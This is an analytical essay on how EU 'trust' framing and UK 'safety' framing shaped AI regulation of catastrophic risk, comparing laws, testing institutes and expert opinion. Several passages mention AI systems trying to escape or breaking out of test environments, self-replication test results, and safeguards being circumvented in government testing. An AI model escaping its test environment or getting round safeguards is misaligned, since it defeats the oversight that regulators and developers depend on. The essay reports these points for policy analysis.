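If the trust framing crowded out catastrophic risk, documents that emphasise trust would leave that risk out, and documents that do not would include it. The people who left it out would have done so because it did not suit the aim of building trust, and governments that chose a different framing would have done more about the danger.

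### What the documents show

| Document | Role of trust | Advanced AI and catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's draft on robotics, 2016 | Almost none | A warning about human survival |
| Parliament's resolution, 2017 | Almost none | No warning |
| Commission's communications, 2018 and 2019 | Minor at first, later central | Nothing on AI that surpasses human intellect |
| Expert group's draft guidelines, December 2018 | Central | Several dangers, with explanations |
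| Expert group's final guidelines, April 2019 | Central | One short paragraph |
| Britain's National AI Strategy, 2021 | The aim of having the world's "most trusted" AI governance | A statement that the government takes the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously |
| AI Act, 2024 | Part of the law's purpose | Duties for the most capable models |

Only the Commission's communications clearly fit the complaint that trust crowded out catastrophic risk. Parliament softened its warning before trust became important, and the expert group explained the dangers and then cut the explanation, both times under the title "Trustworthy AI". In June 2023 Parliament proposed, in the same text, to add "trustworthy" AI to Article 1 of the AI Act and to create duties for all foundation models. Seven documents are too few for a statistical test, but they show that a text can emphasise trust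 and still deal with catastrophic risk.

The evidence about motives is also weak. No one involved in the decisions is on record as saying that a warning should be cut because it would reduce trust. The expert group members who objected to the long-term passage thought the AI it described was unrealistic. The Center for Data Innovation's complaint about the draft's negative tone came closer to a concern about trust, but it was only an outside commenter. Some of those involved may still have had that motive without recording it.

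### How the framing could have done harm

Suppose an official whose job is to increase AI use has enough staff to work on only one of two problems. A hiring tool gives such strange verdicts that employers are cancelling their subscriptions. A new language model sometimes tries to leave its test environment, but customers like it and don't know about this. The official will choose the hiring tool, because only that fix will increase use.

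An official with this job will also prefer familiar products, because people can only distrust what they have heard of. The official will also prefer reassurance to warnings. As a small example, the Coordinated Plan of 2018 called for awareness campaigns on the benefits of AI and did not mention its drawbacks.

The neglect probably weakened the EU's expertise more than its law. Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models late, but those rules took effect in August 2025, while the rules for hiring tools, which were in the original proposal, will not apply until December 2027. But when enforcement against developers began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people. The expert group's 2018 draft had proposed funding research to reduce the uncertainty about long-term risks. If the Commission had funded that research in 2019, it might have had more people who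 knew how to test for loss of control.

### How it could have helped

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU was already negotiating an AI bill. Legislators could add duties for the most capable models to the bill, and they reached a deal just over a year later, almost 46 months after the White Paper of February 2020. At that pace, a law that started with a white paper in December 2022 would not have reached a deal until about October 2026.

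This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because legislators can hurry. In 2026 they amended the Act in less than eight months, but that was a change to an existing law, and the Commission skipped the impact assessment.

Trust only partly explains the bill. It gave consumer groups, ethicists and companies a common aim, which made a broad coalition easier to hold together, but the Commission's wish for a single market might have produced a bill anyway. Because a bill already existed in 2023, legislators could use its penalties and legal basis against a danger that its drafters had hardly considered. The AI Office's power to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the resulting law.

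### Three other explanations

Many experts did not take the danger seriously before 2022. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) reported that many people in the AI community reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, who called it at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described experts as divided into "presentists" and "futurists".

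This explanation fits the timing well. Parliament and the expert group played down the danger while many experts doubted it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of that year EU negotiators had agreed on rules for systemic risk, although the official aim was still trustworthy AI. But expert opinion was never uniform. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) cites a survey in which a number of AI researchers expected some form of high-level machine intelligence within five decades, and policymakers could have taken this as a reason to prepare.

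The Commission's 2021 proposal had no proper place for general-purpose models because it followed the habits of product safety law, and it would have had the same gap even if the Commission had never mentioned trust. But the British government also decided to regulate uses of AI, although it had no single market to build or EU product law to follow, so the preference for regulating uses did not come only from product safety law.

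Industry lobbying explains some of the resistance to binding rules, but it is a weaker explanation for silence about catastrophic risk, because executives of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A company can warn about a danger in public and still oppose a particular law against it. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement, although in 2022 his company had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

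Expert scepticism therefore best explains the silence on catastrophic risk. Product law explains the shape of the proposal, and lobbying helps explain why legislators narrowed the duties. The trust framing probably made the omission easier. An official who thought superintelligence was science fiction had no reason to include it in a plan for increasing AI uptake, and the plan would have seemed complete without it.

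### Britain's turn from trust to safety

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, makes almost the same argument as the Commission, warning that "unless we build public trust, we will miss out on many of the benefits" of AI. It proposes five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, which existing regulators would apply, at first without any new law. The foreword and summary list harm to health, privacy, human rights and national security, but not loss of control.

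In April 2023 the British government announced GBP 100 million for a taskforce to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. In a declaration agreed there, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also called for AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", so they saw no conflict between using the European vocabulary and warning about catastrophe.

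Ministers changed course in about eight months, which suggests the trust framing was not a strong barrier. But the new framing did not lead to a law. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate.

Critics soon made the opposite complaint, that catastrophic risk was crowding out everything else. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a House of Lords committee found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to the opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported that it still supported mandatory safety tests.

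### An institute without a law

The institute's weak point is that companies choose whether to cooperate. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access to their models for testing before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

The institute has still produced evidence that a government could hardly get any other way. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on tests of abilities needed for self-replication at 60% in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. The institute had also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The self-replication tests took place under controlled conditions, so a 60% score does not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet 60% of the time. But a regulator can follow the trend, and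 the expert group's question about a stop button produced no comparable evidence.

In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on loss of control. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan also described talks with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. These talks imply that the institute has no legal right to that access.

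Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. By July 2026 a new Labour government under Andy Burnham was disbanding the department responsible for AI policy. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) covered peers' questions about what would happen to the strategy and the funding. That autumn Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

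In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers as saying that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Copyright law also targets copying rather than danger. A company that licensed all its data could build any model it liked, and a model trained in California could still attack a British hospital.

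On 12 October the government announced plans to prepare for serious incidents caused by AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names loss of control as a danger to essential services and says ministers will consider strengthening a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment a week later to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen. More detailed rules and a consultation with industry will follow. The bill is meant to protect services such as water and energy, so it is far from a general law on how developers train and release models.

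| In late 2026 | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the most capable models | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | No |
| Government testing | The Commission has a legal power to test models | Companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Serious incidents | Developers must report them, though the threshold is unclear | No general duty; ministers are considering reports of incidents and near misses |
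| Power to restrict a model | Yes, including recall | No specific power |
| Specialist staff | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | More than 100 technical specialists |

The staff figures may not count the same kinds of job, but the contrast is clear enough. Britain talked about safety and built expertise, while the EU talked about trust and acquired legal powers. People who think governments mainly need to understand the models will prefer the British result, while those who expect a company to refuse a government request at a critical moment will prefer the European one.

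British MPs now want legal powers too, and they are using trust to argue for them. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British policy. These include having no legal right of access to models, no controls on models that companies use internally, and no power to halt deployment. The committee wants the gaps closed partly because AI must spread through the economy, which it argues "will not happen if AI is not trusted". It adds that AI agents have damaged trust by breaking out of test environments.

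The Commission made the same argument in 2018, but here it supports a power to stop dangerous models, which shows that the trust framing can serve either side. The argument also has a weakness, because surveys show that AI use has kept growing while trust has fallen. If people keep using AI after the next escape, a minister who cares only about uptake will have no reason to close the gaps. The committee makes a stronger argument when it says that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

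### What a comparison of two cases can show

Britain and the EU differ in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the results to their choice of words. Britain has its own intelligence services, while the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were studying existential risk years before ChatGPT. A British prime minister can set up an institute quickly, whereas the Commission works mainly through legislation. Each side might have acted in much the same way under a different slogan.

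The two cases are not independent either. Legislators took some of the AI Act's wording on loss of control from the Bletchley declaration. British ministers may feel less need for a law because large developers that sell their models in the EU already have to follow its rules. And Britain never fully abandoned the language of trust. Narayan told MPs, according to UK Parliament transcripts, that the country would benefit from AI only if people "adopt it with trust".

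California, a third case, suggests that talking about safety can lead to binding rules as well as voluntary measures. In 2025 it passed a law on frontier models that explicitly defines catastrophic risk, for example as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. A better study would cover many governments, record what each knew and feared before it chose its vocabulary, and then compare budgets, staff and laws. Until someone does that, Britain is useful mainly as a counterexample, showing that a government can drop the trust framing without regulating the most capable models.

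International agreement may matter more than either framing. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use the position to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China to take part.

### Do near-term and long-term concerns compete?

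The crowding-out complaint assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to another. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) questioned this in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, arguing that it is a mistake to treat near-term problems, such as privacy and bias, as disconnected from the risks of AI with broad superhuman abilities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes specific ways in which the harms of existing AI make other dangers worse. Disinformation, for instance, could leave a country too divided to respond to a pandemic.

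Stix and Maas suggested that the two camps could work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea they borrowed from constitutional law. People who disagree about fundamental reasons can still agree on a policy when the need is urgent and they are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. Someone worried about online fraud and someone worried about engineered pandemics could both support a rule that developers must test models for misuse. Stix was coordinating the EU's expert group at the time, but the article doesn't draw on that work.

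To show what cooperation can achieve, Stix and Maas point to the technical and social scientists who jointly opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete policy goals, and so helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature and may have weakened its influence on policy.

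Stix and Maas also warn that such an agreement can settle on vague principles instead of policies. They call this the worst of both worlds, because people stop arguing about their disagreements and get no concrete rule in return. The 2019 guidelines came close to this on long-term risk, because the members agreed to a paragraph that required almost nothing. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk are a better example of the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind. The definition covers both disinformation and weapons, and developers have to evaluate their models regardless of which one a legislator feared more.

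The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms, or benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risk without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

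This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and the complaint about the EU is the reverse. They also studied individuals reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out in its review of the experiment that the results leave open what happens to agendas, funding and expertise inside institutions.

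Institutions do have to choose, because an expert who spends the week testing whether a model can help make nerve agents cannot spend it testing a hiring tool. Two recent choices gave present harms lower priority. The British institute ruled out a focus on bias, and the EU's Code of Practice dropped large-scale discrimination from its main list of risks. Neither choice was inevitable. The AI Office could hire people for both kinds of work, and other authorities are already responsible for discrimination by hiring tools, though they can only handle it if governments give them enough staff.
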